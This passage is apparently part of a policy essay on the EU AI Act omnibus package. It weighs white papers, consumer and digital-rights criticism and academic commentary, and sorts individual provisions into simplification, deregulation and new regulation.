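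Simplification can keep protection intact. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act Can Be Simplified Without Losing Its Protective Effect* presents a white paper by Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with people from business, academia and civil society. They found that the main obstacle was the AI Act's poor coordination with other EU laws, rather than the Act itself. The German AI Association helped to find participants, and 15 interviews are too few to measure how common a problem is. Still, the diagnosis is plausible, and removing duplicate paperwork would leave the tests in place.

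Bertelsmann's follow-up study recommends clearer liability along the supply chain, more unified supervision, and support for small firms and civil society. The omnibus unified some supervision in the AI Office. But the Commission had withdrawn its AI liability bill, and ending the literacy duty would not have improved coordination. So one can accept Bertelsmann's argument and still reject the Commission's description of its proposal.

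Critics have mostly called the package deregulation. The European consumer organisation BEUC wrote that it could "only be read as deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", as Armangau reports. Ana Gallego, the Commission's director-general for justice, denies that the Commission is deregulating. In response, *Fewer rules, more innovation?* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), published by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that fear of falling behind in AI is leading the Commission to sacrifice fundamental rights. BEUC is right that the delay reduces protection, but it overstates Big Tech's share of the benefit from the AI bill, since small European vendors also gain time and only smaller companies get the lower fines.

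The legal scholar Raposo (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the requirements, which will be nearly the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026, but it understates the protection people lose during the delay.

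De Gregorio and Ruschemeier call the omnibus package a deregulatory turn but note that the EU is still adding digital rules, such as the planned Digital Networks Act. They expect the combination to make the law more complicated and would rather the EU enforce its existing rules. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for a European Parliament committee, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes.

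The distinction between simplification and deregulation is best applied to one provision at a time. Letting assessment bodies that need approval under two laws submit a single application is simplification. The shorter registration form is mostly simplification, although the public loses some information. The softer literacy duty is mild deregulation, and the ban on AI-made sexual images is new regulation. Postponing the high-risk duties is deregulation while the delay lasts, and permanent deregulation for the systems that avoid the duties because of it. Neither term describes the whole package, since the delay is more than a change in paperwork, and the ban and the AI Office's new powers are not deregulation.
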